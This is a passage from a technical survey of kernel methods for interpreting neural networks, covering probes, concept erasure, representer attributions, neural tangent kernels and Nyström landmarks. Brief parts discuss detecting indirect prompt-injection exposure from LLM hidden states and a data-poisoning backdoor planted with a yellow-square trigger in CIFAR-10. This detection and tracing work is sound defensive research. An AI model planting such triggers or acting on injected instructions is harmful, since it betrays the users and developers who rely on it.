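Tuning is fair only if both kernels get a similar search over their settings on validation samples. Preprocessing must not use the test samples. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) divides its data into five parts and tests on each in turn, fitting the scaling and the reduction to 16 dimensions only on the other four. Its linear probe uses the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model generates an answer, so the answer's tokens cannot reveal the label.

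### From a better fit to a nonlinear encoding

If a nonlinear kernel still fits better in a fair comparison, it may be combining properties that the layer encodes separately and linearly. Suppose one coordinate is +1 for a plural subject and −1 otherwise, and another is +1 for the past tense and −1 otherwise. Their product is −1 when exactly one of the two properties is present and +1 otherwise. As in the four-sample example, a linear kernel cannot predict this product, but a polynomial kernel can, even if the network never computes it. With enough samples, a flexible kernel can predict almost any property that h determines, including many that no one would call part of the network's knowledge.

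An experiment on the board game Othello shows how this can mislead a researcher. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers in 2023 examined a small transformer trained on sequences of moves. Linear probes predicted whether a piece was black or white with only 62% to 75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the pieces as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99% at the fourth of seven layers.

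The two sets of labels differ by a factor that depends on whose turn it is. Let a be +1 if the piece belongs to the player about to move and −1 otherwise, and let b be +1 if black is about to move and −1 otherwise. The piece is black exactly when ab = 1. A researcher who tried only the colour labels could have found that a polynomial kernel did better and concluded that the network encodes the board nonlinearly.

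A nonlinear predictor can do better than a linear one even when the layer stores every property as a direction. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) treats linear storage and linear readout as separate claims and proves a gap between what linear and nonlinear readout can achieve. For example, suppose a layer with two coordinates stores three properties along unit vectors v_1, v_2 and v_3, at 120 degrees to one another. Only one property is present at a time, with positive strength z, so h = z·v_j. Then h·v_1 equals z if the first property is present and −z/2 otherwise, so replacing negative values with zero recovers the first property's strength exactly. No linear function can do this for every z, because it would have to be zero along both v_2 and v_3, and therefore zero everywhere.

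### Evidence for and against linear encoding in language models

The linear representation hypothesis claims that language models represent features as directions. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which all features are linear, from a weak version, in which some are. They list several counterexamples to the strong version. Researchers have found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, and that several models represent numbers along a spiral when adding them.

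A circular representation can still be linear in some senses. If the days of the week are seven points on a circle, a straight line can separate any one of them from the other six, so a linear classifier can recognise Monday. But no single direction gives the order of the days, because Sunday must be next to Monday. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) accordingly describes the hypothesis as a family of claims that differ in which representations they count as the same.

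Direct comparisons from 2026 mostly find no benefit from nonlinear probes. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) looked for information about how people speak, rather than what they say, in models that process both audio and language. Across 19 layers, neural probes with one hidden layer scored an average of 1.0 point worse than linear ones, ranging from 4.1 points worse to 0.4 points better. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) tested whether a model's activations reveal that it has read text containing malicious instructions. Averaged over four layers, the linear probe ranked a positive example above a negative one 96.4% of the time, and two kinds of neural probe did worse.

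These results support linear readout for those properties, but they do not rule out additional nonlinear information. A neural probe can compute the same function as a linear one, so when it does worse, the likely reason is overfitting or poor training. A better-trained nonlinear probe might still do slightly better than a linear one, as the truncated polynomial classifiers did.

Linear encoding also seems to depend on a model's training data. Lee and colleagues report that a linear map can connect countries to their capitals in two language models, but researchers found no such map for companies and their chief executives. The pairs with a linear map appear together more often in the training text. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong hypothesis "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but finds abundant evidence that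 directions approximate some features. Lee and colleagues propose that every claim of linear encoding name the model, the layer, the feature and the data. A claim of nonlinear encoding needs the same details, along with the scale of the labels.

### Removing a concept for one kernel

Researchers can also look for a concept by trying to remove it from the representations. If no predictor can recover the concept afterwards, the change they made should show where it was. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea to gender in GloVe, a set of word vectors in which some words are more associated with male or female contexts.

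The linear version trains a classifier to predict gender while training a projection to prevent this by removing one direction from the vectors. The kernel version removes one direction from the feature space instead. As in the representer theorem, that direction is a weighted sum of the training samples' feature vectors. Solving the kernel version exactly takes time proportional to the fourth power of the number of samples, which is impractical beyond a few hundred. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore used the Nyström approximation, which replaces the kernel matrix with a low-rank version, to give each word 1,024 approximate features, and then ran the linear version on those features.

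The result is altered features, but most uses require ordinary word vectors. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to change each original vector so that its features matched the altered ones. They tested polynomial, radial basis, Laplace, linear and sigmoid kernels, and two mixtures of these. Before the removal, classifiers with each kernel predicted gender with over 99% accuracy.

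The table gives accuracy in percent after the removal. The predictor in the "same kernel" column has the kernel and settings used for the removal. The other polynomial and radial basis predictors have different settings, and the neural network has one hidden layer.

| Kernel used for removal | Same kernel | Polynomial | Radial basis | Linear | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 54 | 98 | 96 | 54 | 97 |
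| Polynomial | 59 | 98 | 96 | 55 | 97 |
| Radial basis | 69 | 98 | 96 | 59 | 97 |
| Laplace | 75 | 98 | 96 | 61 | 97 |

The removal partly protected against the same kernel but not against a different nonlinear one. Changing only the settings restored most of the accuracy. Mixing the kernels did not help either, since the neural network still reached 97% accuracy.

A linear classifier could predict gender almost perfectly from the original vectors. After the linear information was removed, nonlinear predictors could still recover gender, which Ravfogel and colleagues take as evidence that the vectors encode it nonlinearly. The encoding was therefore redundant, and the success of the nonlinear predictors does not rule out a linear encoding in the original vectors.

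Such a removal does not show that the information about a label is gone. It is gone only if no function of the representation can predict the label better than chance. In the four-sample example, a linear classifier cannot tell the two classes apart, but the product ab identifies them without error. An experiment can support only a narrower statement, such as "a radial basis classifier with this γ, this penalty and these training samples reached 69%".

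The 69% reflects the limits of one fitted classifier, so even saying that gender information is "gone for the radial basis kernel" would be too strong. With enough samples and a weak enough penalty, an expansion with this kernel can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, whatever the value of γ. If no such expansion could predict gender, no other continuous predictor could either.

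Failure by a richer predictor can also be misleading. After the polynomial removal, a classifier with an equal mixture of all the kernels scored 49%, while a polynomial kernel alone scored 98% and a radial basis kernel alone scored 96%, though their settings may have differed from those in the mixture. An auditor who tried only the mixture would have concluded that the removal had worked.

The removal still weakened the association between gender and academic field, as measured by a standard test that compares how closely male and female names lie to the names of scientific and artistic fields. The test score fell from 1.56 to between 0.71 and 0.75 for every kernel, including the linear one. The vectors agreed with human judgments of word similarity almost as well as before, with a correlation of at least 0.387, compared with 0.400 before the removal. Whether the choice of kernel matters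 therefore depends on the aim, which may be to stop a predictor or to weaken an association.

### From encoding to use

Lee and colleagues distinguish between forming a representation and using it. Probes provide evidence only about whether a representation has formed. To test whether the model uses it, a researcher must change the representation h and check whether the output changes as it would if the feature itself had changed.

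Researchers can intervene by removing a concept, but removing it for one kernel does not stop other kernels from recovering it, so a null result is hard to interpret. Suppose a researcher removes gender with a radial basis kernel at one layer and the model's answers stay the same. The model may not have used gender, or its later layers may have recovered it in another way. Those layers contain small neural networks, and a small neural network recovered gender with 97% accuracy after every removal that Ravfogel and colleagues tried.

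If the answers do change, the removal may have damaged something else. In a separate test on short biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues used the radial basis kernel to remove gender from BERT's representations. Accuracy at predicting each person's profession fell from 76.9% to 74.2%. Removing a random direction of similar size would help show how much of an effect is specific to the concept.

A probe that fits better can be a worse guide for an intervention. *H-Probes* (2026) trained linear distance probes to recover hierarchies from language models, then removed the directions the probes had found. Keeping more principal components, up to 50, made the probe fit better but the removal less targeted.

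An intervention can show that a network uses a nonlinear form only if it distinguishes that form from the separate coordinates it combines. If a network uses the product ab, reversing the sign of either coordinate should change the output, and reversing both should restore it. If it uses only a, reversing b should have no effect. If it adds separate contributions from a and b, reversing both should change the output by the sum of the two individual changes. A polynomial kernel would predict ab equally well in all three cases.

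Most of the causal evidence so far concerns single directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that moving activations along vectors for sentiment, truthfulness or refusal reliably changes the corresponding behaviour. The radial basis steering experiments on Gemma used a direction that varies with the input, but they do not show that the later layers compute anything like a radial basis kernel.

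## Whether the expansion reproduces the network it explains

A kernel expansion fitted to a network's output is easier to check than a concept classifier, because running the network gives the correct answer for any input without human labels. But the expansion can match the network closely and still divide its output among the training samples in a misleading way, because many sets of example weights can describe the same function.

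### Axioms for dividing an output among training samples

Let φ(i → x) be the part of a network's output at x that an explanation attributes to training sample i. Tsai and colleagues start with five requirements on φ and show that a kernel follows from them.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Self-explanation | A sample with no effect on itself has no effect on any input. |
| Symmetric zero | If samples i and j both affect themselves and i has no effect on j, then j has no effect on i. |
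| Symmetric cycle | Around any loop of samples, the product of the attributions is the same in both directions. |
| Continuity | A small change in x changes each attribution only slightly. |
| Irreducibility | The matrix of attributions among any set of training samples has a determinant of at least zero. |

By their theorem, an explanation satisfies these axioms exactly when

φ(i → x) = α_i k(x_i, x)

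for some weights α_i and some continuous positive definite kernel k. They call such explanations generalized representers, and representer point selection is one of them.

For three samples, the symmetric cycle axiom requires

φ(1 → 2) φ(2 → 3) φ(3 → 1) = φ(1 → 3) φ(3 → 2) φ(2 → 1).

In a kernel expansion, both sides contain the same three weights and the same three similarities. Sample 1 can affect sample 2 more than sample 2 affects sample 1 only if sample 1 has the larger weight.

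A critic could reject several of the axioms. Suppose a network would classify a photograph correctly without training on it, but removing the photograph changes the course of training and the prediction for another photograph. If influence means the effect of retraining, the photograph influences another input but not itself, which violates the self-explanation axiom. The symmetric cycle axiom excludes most sums of expansions with different kernels. TracIn is such a sum, because it adds up attributions from several checkpoints saved during training. The continuity axiom rules out giving all the credit to the nearest sample, because the credit jumps when another sample becomes nearest. For text, continuity only makes sense when applied to word vectors, since words don't change gradually.

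The irreducibility axiom, as Tsai and colleagues word it, is stricter than their theorem, which allows any real weights. In the four-sample example, the polynomial expansion gives A a weight of 1/8 and C a weight of −1/8. The attributions from A are 9/8 to itself and 1/8 to C, and those from C are −1/8 to A and −9/8 to itself, so the determinant is −1.25. This negative determinant violates the axiom, even though the expansion is an ordinary one with weights of both signs. Reversing the sign of each row with a negative diagonal entry before taking the determinant would fix this.

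The axioms also give no reason to prefer one kernel over another, because linear, polynomial and radial basis kernels over a layer's latent representations all produce attributions of the form the theorem requires.

### When the attributions add up to the output

Tsai and colleagues separately treat a sixth axiom, efficiency, which requires the attributions to sum to the network's output at every input. An expansion can meet this requirement exactly only if the network's output function is a weighted sum of the functions k(x_i, ·).

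Whether the expansion reproduces the network depends on the kernel. For a last layer without a constant, f = w·h, with 512 units and 50,000 training images, the linear kernel can reproduce the output exactly if the images' latent representations span all 512 dimensions. A degree-2 polynomial kernel with a positive offset has 131,841 terms, and 50,000 samples generally can't cancel all the unwanted ones while leaving w·h. The radial basis kernel can't match the output exactly everywhere, because its expansion never exceeds Σ|α_i| in size, while w·h grows without limit. A more flexible kernel is therefore not necessarily more faithful, though it may come very close on realistic inputs.

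When no exact weights exist, Tsai and colleagues fit a surrogate f by minimising the difference between its output and the network's, plus a penalty on ‖f‖. The attributions add up to the surrogate's output, so their sum differs from the network's output by the surrogate's error at that input. A user can compute this error and report it beside the list of examples.

### Three ways to obtain the weights

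Tsai and colleagues compare three sources for the weights. The first is the fitted surrogate, which weights each sample in proportion to the loss derivative at the surrogate's own prediction for that sample.

Alternatively, one can skip the fit and take the derivative at the network's prediction:

α_i = −∂L(f(x_i), y_i)/∂f(x_i).

Tsai and colleagues argue that the network's derivative approximates the surrogate's because the surrogate is close to the network and a well-trained network is close to the labels. This argument is weak for ranking samples. As both derivatives approach zero, the difference between them shrinks, but they can still rank the samples completely differently. Using the network's derivative for the weights also doesn't guarantee that the attributions sum to the output.

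The remaining option is to add up the derivatives during training. If gradient descent with a fixed kernel starts from the function f⁰, the function after any number of steps is

f(x) = f⁰(x) + Σ_i α_i k(x_i, x), with α_i = −Σ_t (η_t/|B_t|) ∂L_i/∂f(x_i).

The sum over t covers the steps whose batch B_t includes sample i, η_t is the learning rate, and each derivative uses the function at that step.

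Training on the four samples with the polynomial kernel starts with all weights at zero and uses half the squared error as the loss. Each step adds 1/16 of each sample's error to its weight, so the error on each sample starts at 1 and halves at every step. After ten steps the error is about 0.001, so the final derivatives contain almost no information, but the accumulated weights are ±0.1249, close to the exact solution of ±0.125.

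In their experiments, Tsai and colleagues take these derivatives from the network's own training run, which avoids fitting a surrogate. But the formula assumes a fixed kernel, and a network's features change as it trains, so the attributions may not add up to the network's output.

### Neural tangent and influence kernels

The kernels in earlier sections compare two inputs through their latent representations at one layer. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) compares them through the gradients of the output with respect to all the parameters θ:

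k(x, x') = ∇_θ f(x)·∇_θ f(x').

It is large when a small change to the parameters that raises the output at x would also raise it at x'. Consider a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = Σ_j v_j max(0, u_j·x), and call a hidden unit active when u_j·x is positive. Differentiating with respect to every v_j and u_j gives

k(x, x') = h·h' + (x·x') Σ_j v_j²,

where the sum covers the units that are active for both inputs. The first term is the linear kernel over the hidden layer. The second also depends on the raw inputs, so two inputs with identical latent representations can have different similarities to a third. No kernel over that layer alone can make this distinction, whether it is linear, polynomial or radial basis.

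There is also a theoretical reason to use the NTK. Engel and colleagues cite results that a network trained by gradient descent is equivalent to a kernel machine whose kernel is the sum of the NTKs from all training steps. The NTK at the end of training is only one term in that sum. An infinitely wide network is equivalent to a kernel machine with a single NTK, but such networks do not learn features the way ordinary networks do.

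The influence kernel inserts the inverse of the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss:

k(x, x') = ∇_θ f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇_θ f(x').

Weighting the kernel by the inverse Hessian of the loss, H⁻¹, shrinks parameter directions in which the loss rises steeply and magnifies those in which it is nearly flat. Combining this kernel with the derivatives at the network's predictions gives influence functions. The kernel is valid only if all eigenvalues of H are positive, which training a neural network does not guarantee.

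Both kernels use more of the network than a last-layer kernel, but their features are harder to interpret. Each feature measures how sensitive the output is to one parameter, and the text classifiers that Tsai and colleagues tested have 1,602,257 parameters. A reader can still inspect the examples and their weights, but has no short list of latent coordinates.

### Deletion tests

Tsai and colleagues also compared kernels with their deletion test, which removes the training samples ranked as most harmful to a prediction and retrains the network. They removed samples in steps of 2% of the training set and averaged the rise in the score, using 50 networks for each image dataset and 200 for each text dataset, with ten test inputs per network.

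The comparison with representer points changed the weights and kept the last-layer kernel. The table below keeps the tracked weights and changes the kernel.

| Kernel | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Toxicity | AGnews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 3.44 | 2.26 | 1.34 | 2.14 |
| NTK before training | 3.18 | 1.35 | 0.63 | 1.81 |
| NTK halfway through training | 3.63 | 2.67 | 1.90 | 2.54 |
| NTK after training | 3.52 | 3.26 | 2.08 | 2.56 |
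| Influence | 3.66 | 3.46 | 0.42 | 0.92 |

The final NTK scored higher than the last-layer kernel on all four datasets. On MNIST, the difference of 0.08 is much smaller than the 95% intervals of almost ±0.5, but on CIFAR-10 and the toxicity data the intervals do not overlap. Information from earlier layers therefore seems to help on some tasks. The influence kernel did best on images and worst on AGnews and the toxicity data. For text, however, the researchers computed it from only the last layer's parameters because the full Hessian was too large, so the text scores don't show how the full influence kernel would perform.

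The source of the weights can matter as much as the kernel. With the final NTK on MNIST, the score was 1.88 with surrogate weights, 2.41 with derivatives at the network's predictions, and 3.52 with tracked weights. Even the NTK of an untrained network reached 3.18 with tracked weights. On CIFAR-10, the kernel mattered more than the source of the weights. Scores ranged from 1.35 to 3.46 across kernels with tracked weights, but only from 2.27 to 3.26 across weight sources with the final NTK.

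TracIn violates the symmetric cycle axiom and does not fit the theorem's form, but it still had the highest score on MNIST, at 4.20. Its lead over the influence kernel was about the size of the uncertainty, and it trailed the final NTK on the other three datasets.

These results cannot be used to rank the kernels this survey compares, because the experiment included no polynomial or radial basis kernel over latent representations. The test also measures how retrained networks behave, not whether an expansion reproduces the original network.

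### Rank agreement with the network

Engel and colleagues measure agreement with the original network directly. Their surrogate, a kernel generalised linear model, computes a score for each class c,

s_c(x) = Σ_i W_ci k(x_i, x) + b_c,

and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. For CIFAR-10, with ten classes and 50,000 training images, there are 500,000 weights. They attribute W_ci k(x_i, x) + b_c/N to sample i, where N is the number of samples. Spreading the constant equally makes the attributions sum to the surrogate's score, but this equal split has nothing to do with what each sample contributed.

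The full NTK has an entry for every pair of images and every pair of classes, or 250 billion entries for CIFAR-10. The researchers therefore use a "trace NTK", which sums the gradient products for matching classes and divides by the gradients' lengths, so identical inputs have a similarity of 1. To reduce computation, another version first projects each gradient onto 10,240 random directions. The pseudo-NTK adds the gradients of all the classes before comparing inputs.

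They measure agreement with Kendall's τ. For every pair of test inputs, one checks whether the network and the surrogate agree on which input has the higher probability for its correct class. Then

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs)/(all pairs).

A τ of 0.776 means the two order about 89% of pairs the same way. The trace NTK's τ ranged from 0.70 to 0.88 across eight combinations of network and dataset.

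They chose τ because the Pearson correlation can be high for unrelated models. Suppose two models are nearly always right but make independent errors, and each output is close to 0 or 1 with a little random noise. The two clusters of points push the Pearson correlation to almost 1, while τ is only about 0.5. The correlation of almost 1 that Yeh and colleagues reported for their surrogate has this weakness.

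The next table compares kernels on ResNet18, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, and on BERT, trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical. The accuracy gap is the surrogate's test accuracy minus the network's, in percentage points. The shared-error rate is the fraction of inputs on which the surrogate and the network give the same wrong answer, out of all inputs that at least one of them misclassifies. The projected and activation kernels are also normalised.

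| Kernel | ResNet18: τ | Accuracy gap | Shared errors | BERT: τ | Accuracy gap | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace NTK | 0.776 | −0.30 | 0.75 | 0.81 | +0.1 | 0.67 |
| Trace NTK, not normalised | 0.658 | −0.52 | 0.65 | 0.5 | +0.6 | 0.71 |
| Trace NTK, projected | 0.737 | −0.20 | 0.77 | 0.80 | +0.1 | 0.61 |
| Pseudo-NTK, projected | 0.407 | −0.30 | 0.71 | 0.72 | +0.5 | 0.86 |
| Activations from several layers | 0.768 | −0.32 | 0.80 | 0.65 | −0.3 | 0.86 |
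| Last-layer activations | 0.630 | −0.20 | 0.73 | 0.52 | −0.1 | 0.91 |

The ResNet18 results show why test accuracy is a poor measure of faithfulness. The trace NTK and the projected pseudo-NTK have the same accuracy gap, but their τ values are 0.776 and 0.407.

The best kernel also depends on the measure of faithfulness. On BERT, the last-layer kernel has almost the lowest τ but the highest rate of shared errors. A user who wants to explain the network's mistakes might prefer it, while someone interested in the network's confidence would choose the trace NTK. On ResNet18, activations from several layers did nearly as well as the trace NTK without gradients, but this result comes from a single trained network.

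τ can be high even when the probabilities differ. If the network's probabilities for three inputs are 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 and the surrogate's are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, τ is 1. Engel and colleagues fit a curve that maps the surrogate's outputs to the network's, but after a nonlinear mapping the attributions no longer add up to the output. τ also uses only the probability of the correct class, so it does not measure how the models rank the other classes.

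When the researchers fitted the surrogate to the network's outputs instead of the training labels, τ for the trace NTK fell from 0.776 to 0.442 on ResNet18 and from 0.81 to 0.50 on BERT. They suggest that a surrogate may agree better with the network when both solve the same training problem. Both surrogates use the same kernel, so the drop must come from the fitting procedure or from how well the fit carries over to test inputs, not from a limit on what the kernel can express. A reported τ therefore depends on the fitting method as well as the kernel.

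Even a faithful surrogate may not have a short explanation. Engel and colleagues found that, in the attributions they examined, the highest-ranked training images contributed little to a class score compared with the rest, so they warn that showing only the highest-ranked images can mislead.

Computing the trace NTK took 389 hours for ResNet18 and 1,200 hours for BERT. The projected version took 1.12 hours for ResNet18 and 22 minutes for BERT, and lowered τ only slightly.

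### Agreement on unusual inputs

A surrogate that agrees with a network on ordinary test images can fail on others. Engel and colleagues added a yellow square to a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and changed their labels to one target class. The trained network then gave that label to test images with a yellow square.

On clean images, the last-layer surrogate was 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the network and had a τ of 0.552. On images with the square, it was 81 points less accurate, so it gave a different class from the network on at least 81% of them, yet its τ fell only to 0.454. A user who checked only clean images would have missed the failure, and one who relied on τ alone would have underestimated it. The trace NTK surrogate stayed within 0.1 points of the network's accuracy on the altered images.

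The researchers also tested whether each kernel could trace altered test images to altered training images. They flagged a test image if at least three of its five most similar training images had the square. With the trace NTK, they flagged all the altered test images, and 99.99% of the images they flagged were altered. With the last-layer kernel, they flagged about half of the altered test images, and only 1.65% of the images they flagged were altered.

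The unnormalised trace NTK did almost as well at this task as the normalised one, although its surrogate had a τ of only 0.125 on altered images. A kernel can therefore retrieve the relevant training examples even when the surrogate built from it ranks inputs very differently from the network. The retrieval test uses only similarities, not the fitted weights.

In another experiment, Engel and colleagues trained small networks to distinguish the digits 1 and 7 and built support vector classifiers from their NTKs. They then altered the images slightly to cause errors. The support vector classifiers were much more vulnerable to these changes than the networks, so agreement on natural digits is weak evidence that the two will agree on deliberately altered ones.

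### Surrogates for subsets of training tasks

Direct comparisons of linear and radial basis surrogates do exist for a different kind of input. Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, predict how well a model performs after training on a given subset of tasks. The input is a list of zeros and ones showing which tasks the subset includes, not a latent representation. The kernel expansion is

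g(s) = Σ_i θ_i k(s_i, s),

where each stored s_i is a subset with a known or estimated result. The squared distance in the radial basis kernel is the number of tasks on which two subsets differ.

A linear surrogate assigns each task a fixed effect. Zhang and colleagues prove that these effects approximate influence functions when tasks barely interact. On breast cancer data with logistic regression, both methods correlated at 0.97 or higher with the effects of removing one training sample and retraining. A radial basis surrogate can also represent interactions, such as two tasks that help only together.

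The method estimates the result for each subset from the gradients of one initial model, which avoids training a model on every subset. The average error of this approximation was between 0.4% and 2.4% in four settings. The surrogates are then fitted by ridge regression and evaluated by the rank correlation between predicted and actual performance on subsets.

| Setting | Linear surrogate | Radial basis surrogate |
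|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Modular quadratic formula | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Film reviews, choice of prompt examples | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Coin-flip puzzles, choice of prompt examples | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Robot manipulation | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The radial basis surrogate did better in every setting, but some differences are uncertain. For modular arithmetic and robot manipulation, the researchers sampled 50 subsets and used 40 for fitting, leaving only ten for testing. The abstract describes the gain as a 25% higher correlation with leave-one-out retraining, whereas the main results are correlations over random subsets.

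Zhang and colleagues give each task a single score by averaging the surrogate's predictions over random subsets that include it. This can hide the interactions that motivated the nonlinear kernel. Suppose performance improves only when a subset contains exactly one of two tasks, and each task has a 50% chance of inclusion. The average is then the same with or without either task, so both appear to have no effect.

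The gain may not come entirely from nonlinearity either. In the prompt experiments, each subset contained four of 50 examples, so two subsets differed in at most eight positions. Over such small distances, the radial basis kernel is almost exactly linear at γ = 0.00001, the smallest value Zhang and colleagues tried. Its rank correlation was still 0.51, compared with 0.54 at the default γ. The 0.54 matches the coin-flip result. If both scores come from the coin-flip puzzles, an almost linear function accounts for most of the improvement over the linear surrogate's 0.43, and the likely cause is a difference in regularisation.

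## Approximate kernel matrices and the stability of explanations

A concept classifier with 400 samples has a 1.3 MB kernel matrix K, small enough for a laptop to store and to solve for the example weights exactly. A surrogate fitted to a network's whole training set needs far more memory and computation. With n samples and d latent coordinates, computing K takes about n²d multiplications, storing it takes n² numbers, and solving for the weights takes on the order of n³ operations. At n = 100,000, K takes 80 GB in double precision, and doubling n makes solving take eight times as long. Most approximations save memory and time by keeping fewer samples, which also leaves fewer examples to show a person.

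### When explicit features are cheaper

The linear kernel doesn't need K at all if there are fewer latent coordinates than samples. Let H be the n by d matrix of latent representations. Kernel ridge regression with a linear kernel gives the same function as

w = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹Hᵀy,

and HᵀH has only d² entries. For 512 units it takes up 2 MB, and computing it for 100,000 samples takes about 26 billion multiplications, a matter of seconds. The example weights then follow from α_i = (y_i − w·h_i)/λ, so the user still gets both readings of the function.

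A polynomial kernel allows the same shortcut if it has few enough features. With 50 coordinates and degree 2, there are 1,326 features, and the matrix to solve takes 14 MB. With 512 coordinates, there are 131,841 features, more than the number of samples, and the matrix would take 139 GB. The radial basis kernel has infinitely many features, so it always needs K or an approximation.

### The Nyström approximation

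The Nyström approximation keeps m of the n samples as landmarks. For kernel ridge regression, it works as follows:

1. Choose the landmarks, either at random or by a rule that spreads them out.
2. Compute K_nm, the n by m table of similarities between all samples and the landmarks, and K_mm, the table among the landmarks.
3. Fit a function that uses only the landmarks as centres, f(h) = Σ_l β_l k(h_l, h), with the weights β = (K_nmᵀK_nm + λK_mm)⁻¹K_nmᵀy.

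With 1,000 landmarks, K_nm takes up 0.8 GB instead of 80 GB, and solving takes on the order of nm² = 10¹¹ operations instead of 10¹⁵. All 100,000 samples still affect the fit, because each has a row in K_nm, but only the landmarks have weights.

This procedure is equivalent to replacing K with K_nm K_mm⁺ K_nmᵀ, where K_mm⁺ is the pseudoinverse of K_mm. It projects each feature vector Φ(h_i) onto the space spanned by the landmarks' feature vectors. Similarities that involve a landmark stay exact, while the others lose any contribution from the parts of the feature vectors outside that space. The relative residual measures this loss as the sum of the squared lengths of the discarded parts, divided by the sum of the squared lengths of all the feature vectors.

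The four-sample example shows how the choice of landmarks matters. Samples A and B have the label +1, and C and D have the label −1. The table uses the degree-2 polynomial kernel with offset 1, two landmarks and λ = 0.

| Landmarks | Relative residual | Scores of A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | 49% | 1, 0, −1, 0 |
| A and B | 49% | 0.77, 0.77, 0.15, 0.15 |
| A and B, plus a constant | 49% | 1, 1, −1, −1 |

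The residual is the same in every row, but the functions differ. With A and B as landmarks and no constant, C and D get the wrong sign. Adding a constant corrects all four scores, but the explanation still consists of two positive samples and no negative ones.

### Random features

Gaussian processes are a probabilistic relative of kernel ridge regression, and their computation time also grows with the cube of the number of training examples. Young (2026), in *Characterizing the Representational Capacity of Neural Processes*, lists random Fourier features and inducing points, which serve as landmarks, among the usual approximations.

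For the radial basis kernel, each random Fourier feature has the form √(2/D)·cos(v_j·h + b_j). The vector v_j comes from a normal distribution with variance 2γ in each coordinate, and b_j is a random angle. On average, the dot product of two samples' feature vectors equals their kernel value. The fit is then an ordinary linear regression on D features, and the formula for α_i above can still give every training sample a weight.

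The errors can make a ranking unreliable, though. When the true similarity is 0.37, the typical error with 1,000 features is about 0.03. That is about four times the spread of similarities in the earlier example of a layer with 4,096 independent units. A list of the most similar examples there would mostly reflect the random draw, even if the predictions were acceptable.

### How many landmarks a kernel needs

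The eigenvalues of K limit how well any set of landmarks can approximate it. With m landmarks, the total residual is at least the sum of the eigenvalues after the m largest. If the eigenvalues fall quickly, a few landmarks are enough.

A linear kernel over 512 units has at most 512 nonzero eigenvalues, so any 512 landmarks with linearly independent representations reproduce K exactly, however many samples there are. In the four-sample example, the linear kernel's eigenvalues are 4, 4, 0 and 0, so landmarks A and C are enough to reproduce its matrix exactly. The polynomial kernel's eigenvalues are 12, 8, 8 and 8, so leaving out any landmark causes a large error.

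For the radial basis kernel, the decay depends on γ. When γ is small, a few landmarks capture nearly all of K. When γ is so large that K is almost the identity matrix, 1,000 landmarks among 100,000 samples leave about 99% of K unexplained. The values of γ that make a list of neighbours informative can therefore also require many landmarks to approximate the kernel, unless the samples form clusters tight enough for one landmark to represent each.

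In *Certified Approximation for Interpretable Representer Landmarks*, Mukherjee, Verma and colleagues (2026) measured how the residual shrinks as landmarks are added, using MNIST digits and Adult, a set of census records labelled by income. With m landmarks, the residual fell in proportion to m^(−0.69) on MNIST and m^(−0.74) on Adult. Halving it therefore takes about 2.7 times as many landmarks on MNIST and 2.6 times as many on Adult, and there is no natural point at which to stop adding them.

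Mukherjee and colleagues use the effective dimension to help choose m. It equals the effective number of parameters in kernel ridge regression, and at λ = 10 it was 496 for MNIST and 1,235 for Adult. They treat this as a rule of thumb, because the user chooses λ and the effective dimension doesn't guarantee an accurate ranking of examples.

### Which examples can appear

A list of 1,000 landmarks is easier to inspect than one of 100,000 samples, but explanations can then include only those landmarks. Yeh and colleagues traced 12 misclassified antelopes to four mislabelled training images. If the landmarks had been a random 2% of the training set, there would have been an 8% chance that they included at least one of those four images.

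In exact kernel ridge regression, a sample's weight is its remaining error divided by λ. A landmark's weight can't be read this way, because the landmark also stands in for the samples that the approximation left out.

The choice of landmarks can make explanations unstable even when predictions barely change. Two independent random draws of 1,000 landmarks from a million samples share one sample on average. Two surrogates built from them could give the same prediction for almost every input and still show a user entirely different examples.

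Any stored sample is also a privacy risk. Barzilai and colleagues prove, for the radial basis kernel and several others, that an attacker who exactly matches the model's outputs at enough random inputs recovers every stored sample with a nonzero weight. If the kernel is over latent representations, the attacker recovers the stored vectors but not the original photographs.

### Landmarks for networks trained without labels

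*Interpretable Self-Supervised Learning via Representer Landmarks and Nyström Approximation* (Zarvandi, Timothy and colleagues, 2026) uses landmarks to explain networks that learn without labels. Such a network might learn to give similar representations to two altered versions of the same photograph. It has no class score to explain, so the paper's method, KREPES, explains how the network arranges its representations.

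The kernel is an empirical neural tangent kernel, based on the trained network's gradients, so the results don't compare linear, polynomial and radial basis kernels over a layer. They do show what landmarks can achieve when the full matrix is infeasible, with 1,000 landmarks for tabular datasets of a million samples and 2,000 for ImageNet's 1.2 million images.

To support landmark counts of this size, Zarvandi and colleagues cite a 2017 result that a number of landmarks proportional to √n is enough for kernel ridge regression to reach the best achievable accuracy. For a million samples, √n is 1,000. The theorem concerns prediction error in supervised regression, so it doesn't show that 1,000 landmarks are enough for a self-supervised objective or for a trustworthy list of examples.

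The output is a vector of several hundred numbers, so each landmark has a row of coefficients A_l instead of a single weight. KREPES first sets these rows from the leading eigenvectors of K_mm, which reflect only the similarities between landmarks. It then takes one Gauss–Newton step, an update that uses the slope and approximate curvature of the self-supervised loss. If ΔA_l is the change in landmark l's row, its influence on an input x is

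I(l, x) = k(x_l, x)·‖ΔA_l‖.
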